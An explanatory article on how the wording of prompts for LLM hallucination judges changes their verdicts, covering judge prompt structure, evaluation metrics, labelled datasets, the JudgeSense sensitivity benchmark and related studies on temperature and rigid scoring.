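# How prompt wording affects LLM judges that detect hallucinations, and how to choose the prompt automatically

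## What a hallucination judge is and what its prompt contains

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false or unsupported by the document they were given. Researchers call such content hallucination. People can check for it by reading, but this is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model as a hallucination judge, prompting it to decide whether a text contains hallucinated content. The judge prompt is everything the judge receives except the item being judged: the instruction, any definitions and examples, and the required answer format.

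Two developers who want the same check will word the prompt differently, and the same model may then return different verdicts on the same texts. This change in verdicts is called prompt sensitivity. It is one reason some developers no longer write judge prompts by hand and use a prompt optimiser instead. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best.

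Developers use the verdicts of hallucination judges to rank language models, check answers and train detectors, so mistakes in them can matter a good deal. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) ranks models this way. According to its judge, the best of twelve models hallucinated in 7.63% of its responses and the worst in 28.38%. Other developers check each answer before a user sees it. Microsoft's *Exercise* teaches this with a source that gives a tent's price as $250 and a tool that tests whether the answer agrees. Openlayer's *Groundedness* describes a judge that a company can leave running on a deployed system. *CHORD* (2026) trains a hallucination detector on labels from GPT-4o, so any consistent mistake in that judge's prompt can carry over to the detector.

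### Kinds of hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition combines two tests, factuality and faithfulness. Factuality means that a text agrees with facts about the world, whether or not there is a supplied source. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, means that a text agrees with a supplied source. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam" fails on factuality, since the capital is Riyadh. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example that fails only on faithfulness, in which the source gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but contradicts the source.

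A second distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor rules out. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, a summary that places it in Rome contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary of an article about Paris that adds "Paris is home to the largest rainforest in Europe" contains an extrinsic one. Unlike this example, an extrinsic hallucination can also be true.

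Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) count anything that the source does not entail as intrinsic, including additions. If the source is "it is cold and wet", they count the paraphrase "it is cold and windy" as a hallucination, but "it is cold" as only incomplete. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" to mean a failure to recall knowledge from training.

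True but unsupported additions are common, and if a judge's prompt doesn't say how to treat them, the model decides. The annotators of *FaithBench* (2024), a set of model-written summaries with human labels, were instructed 'Do not confuse "faithful" with "factual"', and they had a separate label, "benign", for additions that world knowledge supports but the article lacks. When Tamber and colleagues ran their judge on 84 of these benign summaries, it flagged 34 and passed 50.

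### The judge as a function

A judge takes a prompt *p*, a source *s* (which may be missing) and a text *x*, and returns a verdict *v*:

*v* = J(*p*, *s*, *x*)

Prompt sensitivity is then the change in *v* when *p* changes while *s*, *x* and the model stay the same. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) defines detection in nearly the same way, but without *p*, because it studies small detectors that need no written prompt. These detectors take a source, an optional context and a candidate text, and produce a score that is converted to a yes or a no by a threshold.

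The verdict can take several forms. The prompts in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) require a single word, True for hallucinated or False for supported. The "blind judge" of *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives a question and an answer but no source, and returns a probability between 0 and 1. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits the response into claims and checks each one. The hallucination score is one minus the share of supported claims, so a response with four supported claims out of five scores 0.2. The judge in *CHORD* chooses among "correct", "hallucination" and "abstention". A rule then merges "correct" and "abstention", so that answering "I don't know" doesn't count as an error.

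Each of these designs has a decision threshold, which is how much evidence of hallucination the judge requires before it flags a text. The developer sets this threshold as a number when the judge outputs a probability, but when the judge gives a one-word answer, the threshold depends on the prompt's wording. For example, the *FlashAttention with Statistics* prompt reserves False for an answer that is "fully supported", and deleting "fully" might well change the verdict on some borderline texts.

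How much harm a shifted threshold does depends on how the judge is used. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3-mini found 52 hallucinated responses, Llama 4 Maverick found 71, and Gemini, judging its own work, found 31. Yet the rankings of the three models being compared changed little. Every judge put Llama 4 Maverick last, and only the order of the top two differed. That much variation is tolerable in a leaderboard, but a filter that blocks hallucinated responses would have blocked more than twice as many with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge as with Gemini.

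### One judge prompt, part by part

*GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, a file in Microsoft's open-source libraries for the .NET programming platform, contains a complete example of a longer judge prompt. The prompt has two versions, one for a response on its own and one for a response to a user's question. This is the version without a question:

1. Role. The opening message tells the model "You are an expert in evaluating the quality of a RESPONSE" and announces that a definition, data and tasks will follow.
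2. Definition. Groundedness means that the source directly supports all content in the response, with no unsupported information and no omission of critical details.
3. Criteria. Five levels, each with a name and a sentence of explanation: 1 for a response unrelated to the source, 2 for one that contradicts it, 3 for an accurate response with unsupported additions, 4 for one that leaves out essential details, and 5 for a fully grounded and complete one.
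4. Examples. Two for every level, ten in all. For level 3, the source reports that a company's profits rose by 20%, and the response adds that an aggressive marketing strategy was the cause.
5. Data. Two slots, into which the program pastes the source and the response. Strictly, their contents are the item and not the prompt, but their labels and position belong to the prompt.
6. Request for reasoning. The model must write a brief chain of thought that begins "Let's think step by step:", then a very short explanation.
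7. Answer format. The reasoning, the explanation and a whole-number score each go between their own pair of tags, so that a program can pick out the score.

The code around the prompt fixes the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, at zero. According to a comment in the file, Microsoft tuned the wording for GPT-4o, and results can be especially poor with smaller models.

Each part of the prompt involves a choice, and some are easy to miss. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in completeness, so the score mixes hallucination with omission, and a faithful but short summary can lose a point. In the version for responses to a question, level 2 means an answer on the right topic that doesn't address the question, and level 3 means an attempt to answer that contains incorrect information. A response that contradicts its source therefore belongs at level 2 when there is no question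 and at level 3 when there is one. The file's own example of level 3 is an answer that gives a festival's start date as July 5th when the source has June 5th.

That one point can decide whether an answer passes. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the documentation for a Python counterpart of this judge, gives a default pass mark of 3. If a developer used the same mark with the .NET prompt, both the festival answer and the invented marketing strategy would pass. Catching hallucinations with this rubric requires a higher mark, but a rubric that distinguishes omissions from inventions would be better.

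### The space of possible prompts

Other published prompts fill the same parts differently or leave some out. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) has only a role, a one-line definition ("information that is not supported by the article") and a format with two fields, one for a reason and one for the exact hallucinated words. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) tells the model it is a professional data annotator and supplies five criteria, a list of reading steps and a reminder to ignore style and grammar. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, organize their prompt for question answering by type of error, give labelled examples under each type and end by requiring a "Yes" or "No".

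Some changes to a prompt's wording also change its meaning. Gogoulou and colleagues wrote six prompts for one task, in which a model sees a source sentence and two rewritten versions and must pick out the hallucination. Three of the prompts use the word "hallucination", with or without a definition. In the other three, the model must pick the version that "logically contradicts" the source, the one that "supports" it (so the program has to flip the answer), or the one that is a "bad" paraphrase. But "it is cold and windy" doesn't logically contradict "it is cold and wet", since the weather can be all three. A judge that followed the "logically contradicts" prompt literally would have no reason to pick a version like this, which the dataset labels as hallucinated.

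The space of prompts is the set of all combinations of these choices, and it is too large to list. Suppose a developer writes five alternatives each for the role, the definition, the criteria, the request for reasoning and the answer format. That gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. If the developer also picks four few-shot examples (worked cases with their labels, placed inside the prompt) from a pool of 100, and order counts, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or about 94 million, ways to choose them. Together, these choices give roughly 294 billion prompts, and testing each on 200 texts would take some 59 trillion calls to the model. This count covers only a tiny part of the space because it allows just five wordings of each part. If the instruction can be any string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible instructions. Nearly all are gibberish,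 but no one has a rule that identifies the useful ones in advance. Any method for choosing a prompt therefore tests a small sample, and the methods differ in how they select it.

### Scoring a judge against human labels

To compare two prompts, a developer runs both on texts that people have already labelled and counts the agreements. The labels contain errors of their own, but the usual metrics treat them as the truth. Take an invented case of 200 texts:

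| | Judge flags the text | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a hallucination | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People found none | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Plain accuracy is 170/200 = 0.85, but a judge that passed every text would score 0.75. The other metrics correct for this in different ways.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly hallucinated: 40/60 = 0.67.
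- Recall is the share of hallucinated texts that the judge flags: 40/50 = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the share of clean texts that the judge passes. Specificity here is 130/150 = 0.87, so balanced accuracy is 0.83.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The judge flags 30% of texts and people flag 25%, so two unrelated labellers with these habits would agree on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the texts. Kappa is the gain over that as a share of the possible gain: (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. Zero means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

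F1 needs the most care, partly because it depends on which class counts as positive. If a study takes "grounded" as the positive class, the same 200 verdicts give a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.90. Some studies report macro F1, the average over the two classes, which is 0.81 here. When hallucinations are common, a judge can also get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. Faujdar and Kadvani tested BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, on a set of summaries, about half of which were hallucinated. It caught 99.1% of the hallucinated summaries by flagging almost every summary. Its F1 of 0.658 was the highest of their five methods, although its scores separated hallucinated from clean summaries no better than chance. Such a detector scores near 0.5 on balanced accuracy and near zero on kappa.

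Precision also depends on the share of texts that are hallucinated. On the clear-cut cases in *FaithBench*, the judge of Tamber and colleagues flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and passed 176 of 203 clean ones, for a recall of 0.81, a specificity of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 0.84. Recall and specificity are almost the same as in the invented case, but precision is 0.92 instead of 0.67 because two thirds of the *FaithBench* summaries are hallucinated, compared with a quarter of the invented texts. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live system where hallucinations are rare.

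### The labelled datasets

Hallucinations in the texts are either natural, meaning that a model tried to do its task and failed, or constructed, meaning that a person or a model inserted an error on purpose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) further distinguishes answers given in real conversations with users from answers to questions that researchers chose. It found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from real conversations.

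Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a classifier on each of several datasets. F1 was 99.6% on the constructed hallucinations of HaluEval, but only 66–69% on natural ones, probably because constructed hallucinations share a style that a classifier can learn without checking any facts. A prompt optimiser that works from such examples could learn the same shortcut.

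These datasets recur in the experiments on judge prompts:

- HaluEval is mostly constructed. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write 30,000 plausible but wrong answers, dialogue turns and summaries, and added 5,000 natural ChatGPT responses, of which human labellers marked 19.5% as hallucinated.
- RAGTruth is natural. Six language models answered questions, summarised articles and described businesses from supplied data, and people marked the unsupported words.
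- HaluBench, from the company Patronus AI, holds about 15,000 sets of passage, question and answer from several sources. It is mainly constructed, with a smaller natural part that it takes from RAGTruth.
- LLM-AggreFact pools existing datasets in which people checked claims against documents. Most of the claims are natural model output.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and it tests factuality without a source. People wrote its false reference answers, so these are constructed. Studies that collect models' own answers to the questions get natural ones.
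- The SemEval tasks come from a yearly research competition. SHROOM (2024) covers machine translation, paraphrase and the writing of definitions, and Mu-SHROOM (2025) asks systems to mark the hallucinated words in answers in fourteen languages. Both use natural hallucinations.

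## Measuring how far rewording changes the verdicts

The same judge prompt sent twice can produce two different verdicts, so a developer who rewords a prompt and sees some verdicts change can't yet attribute the changes to the new wording. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness but not all of it, probably because of small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers. To measure prompt sensitivity, the developer has to measure how much more the verdicts change across wordings than across repeats of one wording.

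### The procedure

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a benchmark around this comparison. It covers several kinds of judge, including one that checks facts, and its method also works for a hallucination judge:

1. Write pairs of wordings that ask for the same decision. One pair in the benchmark begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Fact-check the statement below", and both versions ask for a yes or a no.
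2. Check that both wordings offer the same labels and that each label means the same thing. If "yes" means "correct" in one and "contains errors" in the other, a judge that answers both questions correctly will look inconsistent.
3. Send each wording twice for every item, with the same settings.
4. Count how often the two wordings give the same verdict, count how often two calls with one wording do, and subtract. Some answers aren't verdicts, so the developer needs a rule for them in advance. JudgeSense treats an unreadable answer as a disagreement, but it leaves refusals out and reports them separately.
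5. Put an interval on the difference. The usual method is the bootstrap: draw a new set of items at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recompute the difference, do this a few thousand times and keep the middle 95% of the results. If several items come from one document, draw documents instead of items.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a Mistral 7B judge of question answering changed 18% of its verdicts under one alternative prompt. But the alternative prompts also added criteria or dropped the request for an explanation, so the 18% isn't an effect of phrasing alone. The six hallucination prompts of Gogoulou and colleagues have the same problem, since some of them ask a different question.

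### The score and its baseline

The Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS, is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings:

JSS = (1/*n*) Σ δ( J(*p*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), J(*p*ᵢ′, *s*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) )

Here *n* is the number of items, *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ′ are the two wordings for item *i*, and δ is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. Repeat agreement, written JSS_rep, is the same share for two calls with an identical prompt. The measure of prompt sensitivity is the difference:

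ΔJSS = JSS − JSS_rep

A ΔJSS of −0.05 means that rewording costs five percentage points of agreement beyond ordinary noise, a loss of 0.05.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 239 of the 250 factuality items and changed 11, for a JSS of 0.956. Its repeat agreement was 1.000, so ΔJSS is −0.044 and noise is an unlikely cause of the changes. With only 11 changes, though, the rate is uncertain, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 7.7%, or 6 to 19 items. If repeat agreement had also been 0.956, ΔJSS would have been zero, and the 11 changes would have been no evidence of sensitivity to wording.

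A little algebra shows what the subtraction does. Suppose that on some item the judge gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ under one wording and *q*ₖ under the other. Two calls with different wordings agree with probability Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. Two calls with the same wording agree, on average over the two wordings, with probability ½Σ*p*ₖ² + ½Σ*q*ₖ². The difference is

−½ Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

ΔJSS is zero when both wordings lead to the same probabilities and negative otherwise. Two wordings almost never lead to exactly the same probabilities, so the result of testing whether ΔJSS differs from zero depends mostly on how much data there is. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the results for one judge.

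In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how noise affects estimates of prompt variation by labelling byte-identical prompts as different, so that the true variation was zero. They measured variation as the average squared distance between each prompt's verdict probabilities and the mean over all prompts, which is half the JudgeSense loss when there are two prompts. With two calls per prompt, the estimate was 0.0406 without a correction for noise and −0.0053 with it. The correction can also change which judge appears more sensitive to wording. In one comparison, the estimates for a Qwen model and a Gemma model were 0.025 and 0.019 before the correction, and 0.005 and 0.018 after it.

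The repeat baseline can also hide an effect of wording. If one wording always leads to "yes" on an item and the other always to "no", agreement across wordings is 0 and repeat agreement is 1, so the item contributes −1. If noise makes the first wording lead to "yes" 70% of the time and the second 30%, agreement across wordings rises to 0.42, repeat agreement falls to 0.58, and the item contributes only −0.16.

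Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this happen with Claude Haiku 4.5 run inside an agent harness, a program that sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. On factuality, agreement across wordings fell from 0.956 to 0.900, but repeat agreement fell further, from 1.000 to 0.910. ΔJSS therefore shrank from −0.044 to −0.010, even though the judge had become less reliable on both measures. Because of this, they don't interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90. Developers should also measure sensitivity in the system where the judge will run, because it may differ from the sensitivity measured with direct calls.

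### Results for 25 judges

The current version of JudgeSense has 880 items in four tasks. The 25 judges come from eight companies, and all but one ran at temperature zero. Each task has five prompt wordings, which make ten possible pairs, and each item gets one pair. The averages below cover only the judges whose repeat agreement was high enough to make their results interpretable.

| Task | The judge decides | Items | Judges | Average loss of agreement |
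|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | how coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | whether a statement is correct | 250 | 24 | 0.057 |
| Preference | which of two responses is better | 130 | 20 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | which of two passages fits a query | 250 | 24 | 0.034 |

On factuality, the average loss was about 14 verdicts in 250. Four of the 24 judges had losses within 0.02 of zero, while Magistral Small lost 0.140, or 35 verdicts in 250. On coherence, losses ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Model size predicted stability poorly. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, respectively.

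Models from one company tend to behave alike, so 24 judges provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, the average losses on coherence and factuality still exceeded 0.02, but the researchers couldn't establish that the losses on preference and relevance did. The evidence for individual judges is weaker still. For ten of the 24 factuality judges, 250 items were too few to reliably detect a loss of the size measured.

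Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more scores to switch between. Merging scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" reduced the coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.074. A hallucination judge that scores from 1 to 5, like Microsoft's groundedness prompt, will probably look less stable than a yes-or-no judge for the same reason. Most of the coherence changes were a single point, which matters little in an average but can move a text across a pass mark. The comparison doesn't show that yes-or-no judges are safer, because their answers can hide large changes in probability. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%, a judge at temperature zero still answers "yes", and the two verdicts count as perfect agreement.

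Factuality is the closest of the four tasks to hallucination detection, but its items are statements from TruthfulQA, and the judge gets no source document. JudgeSense therefore doesn't measure faithfulness judging directly, and the loss could be larger or smaller for that task. The wordings are one or two short sentences with no definitions, criteria or examples, so they differ much less than prompts that two developers would write independently. For the current version, neither a person nor a model checked that the two wordings in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing. An automatic check confirmed only that the labels and their direction match, that each wording names the right task and that no pair is nearly identical.

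Still, agreement figures like these limit how much accuracy a developer can gain by rephrasing. On a yes-or-no task, every changed verdict is right under one wording and wrong under the other, so two wordings that disagree on 11 of 250 items can differ in accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and by almost nothing if the gains and losses cancel. Developers can't use JudgeSense to tell which wording is better, because it tests each pair of wordings on a separate set of items.

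### Mistakes in the earlier versions

The current benchmark replaces earlier ones whose data Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. An early version with nine judges reported that rewording changed about 37% of factuality verdicts. Eight of the nine had almost the same JSS, between 0.629 and 0.632, although several companies had built them. One of the five wordings caused this. It asked whether the response contained factual errors, so a "yes" meant the opposite of a "yes" to the other four, but the program compared the raw answers. Answers to the inverted wording and to one of the normal ones differed about 97% of the time. Correcting the labels raised JSS to 1.000 for eight judges and to 0.882 for Mistral 7B.

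The near-identical scores pointed to the mistake, because scores that hardly vary between very different models probably reflect the test rather than the models. The same mistake is easy to make with hallucination judges, because "Is the answer supported by the source?" and "Does the answer contain a hallucination?" are both natural questions, but a "yes" to one corresponds to a "no" to the other. A developer can reverse one set of labels before comparing them, but the comparison then also tests whether the model can handle a reversed question. The current version of the benchmark avoids this by wording every question so that "yes" always means the same thing.

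In the preference and relevance tasks of that early version, eight of the nine judges chose option A every time, so their perfect JSS of 1.000 was meaningless. The current version shows every pair in both orders. The early version also limited answers to 20 tokens, which sometimes cut off DeepSeek-R1 before it reached a verdict.

The rebuilt benchmark also had faults at first. The program cycled through the pairs of wordings in step with the alternation between correct and incorrect statements, so a judge could infer the right answer from the pair alone. In the preference task, some responses had contradictory labels, and a perfectly consistent judge would have been marked wrong on nearly half the items. The researchers found such faults by checking how well simple rules that ignore meaning would score, such as always choosing A or always choosing the longer response. Anyone who builds a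 test set for a hallucination judge can run the same check.

They also retracted two conclusions from an intermediate version with three judges, all from Anthropic, because neither held with 25 judges. Those conclusions were that there was no meaningful loss on factuality and that the task matters more than the choice of judge.

### Repeating one prompt fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined repeated judgments in more depth but on few items. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions, judging each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, the share of a question's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. The medians for the two models were lower, at 4% and 6%, but 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. The order of the two answers varied randomly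 between trials, which may have caused some of the flips. At temperature zero, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A flip rate understates how often two calls disagree. If 14% of a judge's verdicts on an item go one way and 86% the other, two calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24, so repeat agreement is 0.76.

Yagubyan also tested wording, but only on ten questions, with two prompts and 20 trials for each. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two judges). The paper presents this as a 25% effect of equivalent prompts, but the evidence for that is thin. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 20 is about 11% to 47%, and one of the prompts wasn't just a paraphrase, because it added step-by-step instructions. Most importantly, the paper doesn't compare two batches of 20 trials with the same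 prompt. If a judge prefers one answer 55% of the time, two such batches will have opposite majorities about 29% of the time by chance alone, so chance could well explain some of the five changes.

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls reduces the noise. On average, 11 calls were enough to match the 50-call majority with 95% probability. But if all the calls use the same prompt, voting doesn't remove the effect of that prompt's wording.

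### Temperature and the effect of wording

Many developers set the temperature to zero to make a judge consistent, but Feng and colleagues found that this can make the choice of wording matter more. Their judges compared pairs of answers, so this isn't direct evidence about hallucination detection. In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 items with 48 prompts, seeing the answers in both orders, with four calls for each combination. When the temperature went from 1 to 0, the probability that two identical calls disagreed fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while prompt variation rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Prompt variation also rose in Gemma4-31B-IT, but by less. Further tests on 320 new items and 24 new prompts confirmed the increase for both models.

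The paper explains this with a simple model in which the judge answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*a*/*T*)) under one prompt and 1/(1 + e^(*a*/*T*)) under another, where *T* is the temperature and *a* is the strength of the preference. With *a* = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, and much of the disagreement looks like noise. At a temperature of 0.2, they are 92% and 8%. As the temperature approaches zero, they approach 100% and 0%. Lowering the temperature reduces the noise that obscured the difference between the prompts, while the underlying preferences stay the same.

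A developer who looked only at agreement across prompts would have missed the growing effect of wording. For Qwen, agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.71 as the temperature fell, because the drop in noise outweighed that effect.

### Stable judges that are wrong

JSS doesn't use the true labels, so a high score is not evidence of accuracy. A judge that passes every text agrees with itself under any wording but catches no hallucinations. A less extreme judge might, under every paraphrase, pass every addition that is true but missing from the source. Its JSS would be high, but its verdicts on the faithfulness of those texts would all be wrong.

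Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether any judge gave the same answer almost every time and found none that did. On factuality, where always giving the same answer would score 0.500, 21 of the 25 judges had an accuracy of at least 0.75, and the best reached 0.960.

Feng and colleagues asked whether a more consistent judge makes better decisions. They ran two prompts, each with the answers in both orders, and combined the four votes into one decision, abstaining when there was no clear winner. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 made the votes more consistent. Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points, but abstentions rose by 14.7, so correct decisions fell by 1.9, which is well within the margin of error. When the researchers instead settled two-against-two ties with a coin toss, accuracy on the same votes rose by 8.0 points, though the interval for this gain also included zero.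 The effect on accuracy differed by 9.8 points between the two rules, with an interval from 1.7 to 18.0, which excludes zero.

This happened because Qwen at temperature zero often chose whichever answer came first. In those cases, reversing the order produced two votes for each answer, and ties rose from 19% to 39% of decisions. A hallucination judge that evaluates one text at a time has no such order effect. But a developer who pools its verdicts over several wordings still has to decide how to handle ties, even if the verdicts are more consistent.

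A stability test should therefore be paired with a test of whether verdicts change when they should. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates edits for both tests. Some keep the meaning and should leave the score unchanged, while others alter the meaning and should change the score. For a hallucination judge, an edit of the second kind could be as simple as changing a date in a faithful summary.

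### The dispute over rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. A program that looks for an exact string will mark a correct answer as wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently. Other programs take the multiple-choice option to which the model gives the highest probability instead of reading its written answer, and that option can also depend on the prompt's format.

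To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with the usual programs where these existed, and also with a language model judge that checked each response against the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with the usual scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of four open-source models was also more consistent with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave nearly the same result on a set of mathematics problems where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, which supports the view that rigid matching was the problem.

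But some sensitivity remains unexplained in their own human-labeled data. People, rather than a scoring program, checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48%.

The larger gap in the argument is that Hua and colleagues reworded only the prompts of the models that answered the questions, not the judge's. They replaced the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini on one benchmark and found similar results, but this tests the choice of judge model, not the wording of its prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues distinguish how a prompt changes the answer a model gives from how it changes the label a model assigns to someone else's answer. The stability that Hua and colleagues found concerns only the answers. Their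 judge also had an easier task than most hallucination judges, since it only had to compare a response with a known correct answer.

Rigid scoring can still distort tests of judges too. The 37% figure from the early version of JudgeSense was this kind of error. Even in the current version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33% of the relevance requests with one wording in each pair and 12% with the other, so much of its apparent sensitivity on relevance may come from formatting. JudgeSense leaves that result out of its conclusions. A developer can spot the same problem by counting unreadable answers separately for each wording before comparing verdicts.

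## Which parts of the wording matter

Rewording the prompt can change a judge's verdicts in two ways. It can move the decision threshold, so the judge flags more or fewer texts of every kind. It can also change how well the judge tells hallucinated texts from faithful ones (its discrimination). The usual metrics mix both effects, so a developer can mistake a judge that has only become stricter for a better one.

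### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose that with wording A a judge flags 60 of 100 hallucinated texts and 10 of 100 faithful ones, and with wording B it flags 80 of the hallucinated texts and 25 of the faithful ones. F1 is higher with wording B (0.78 versus 0.71), but the judge also flags more than twice as many faithful texts.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two effects. It assumes that the judge finds some amount of evidence of hallucination in every text and flags the text if the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amounts for faithful texts form one bell curve, and those for hallucinated texts form another of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

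d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*H* is the share of hallucinated texts that the judge flags (its recall), *F* is the share of faithful texts that it flags (its false alarm rate), and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. d′ is z(*H*) − z(*F*), which gives 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 for wording A and 0.84 − (−0.67), or about 1.52, for wording B. The judge therefore distinguishes hallucinated from faithful texts about equally well with either wording, and only its threshold changes. The threshold's position, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, is −½(z(*H*) + z(*F*)). It falls from 0.51 with A to −0.08 with B, so the judge needs less evidence to flag a text with B.

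Whether B's lower threshold is an advantage depends on how common hallucinations are. If 10% of the texts contained hallucinations instead of half, A would have the higher F1 score, 0.48 compared with 0.40 for B. A developer whose judge outputs a probability could also get B's behaviour by keeping prompt A and lowering the probability threshold for flagging a text.

d-prime has limits too. With 100 texts of each kind, a value of 1.5 has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.9, so small differences mean little. The formula also gives an infinite value if the judge flags all or none of the texts of one kind, and the usual remedy is to add half a text to each count. And if the two curves differ in width, a pure threshold shift will change d′ somewhat.

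### Six prompts for picking out a hallucination

Gogoulou and colleagues tested six prompts that differ in a few identifiable ways, so comparing them helps show which words matter. The test set had 119 English paraphrase items, 119 Swedish ones, and 100 items for each of four translation directions (English to and from French and German). People wrote most of the hallucinations by hand, for example by changing a number or adding a negation. The researchers ran ten open models from four families on the paraphrase items and seven of those models on the translation items. The prompts included no examples, and the models could produce only five tokens, too few for reasoning.

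A model that has to pick one of two versions can't improve its score by flagging more or fewer texts, so its decision threshold doesn't affect F1. Changes in F1 must come from how well the model tells the two versions apart, from a tendency to choose the first or second option, or from answers that the scoring program can't parse.

These are the F1 scores on English paraphrases for four of the models, all tuned to follow instructions:

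| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Hallucination", with a definition | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 2. The same, with the role of an AI judge | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 3. "Hallucination", no definition | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4. "Logically contradicts" | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 5. "Supports", with the answer flipped | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
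| 6. "Bad" paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Three of the four models scored highest with the "supports" prompt. Switching to it from "logically contradicts" raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.87 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.85 for Mixtral-8x22B, but by only 0.02 for Mixtral-8x7B. One possible reason is that the "supports" question always has an answer in this dataset, while the "contradicts" question may have none when a hallucination only adds information. The Mixtral models often replied that both versions or neither were hallucinations, and the program counted such replies as invalid.

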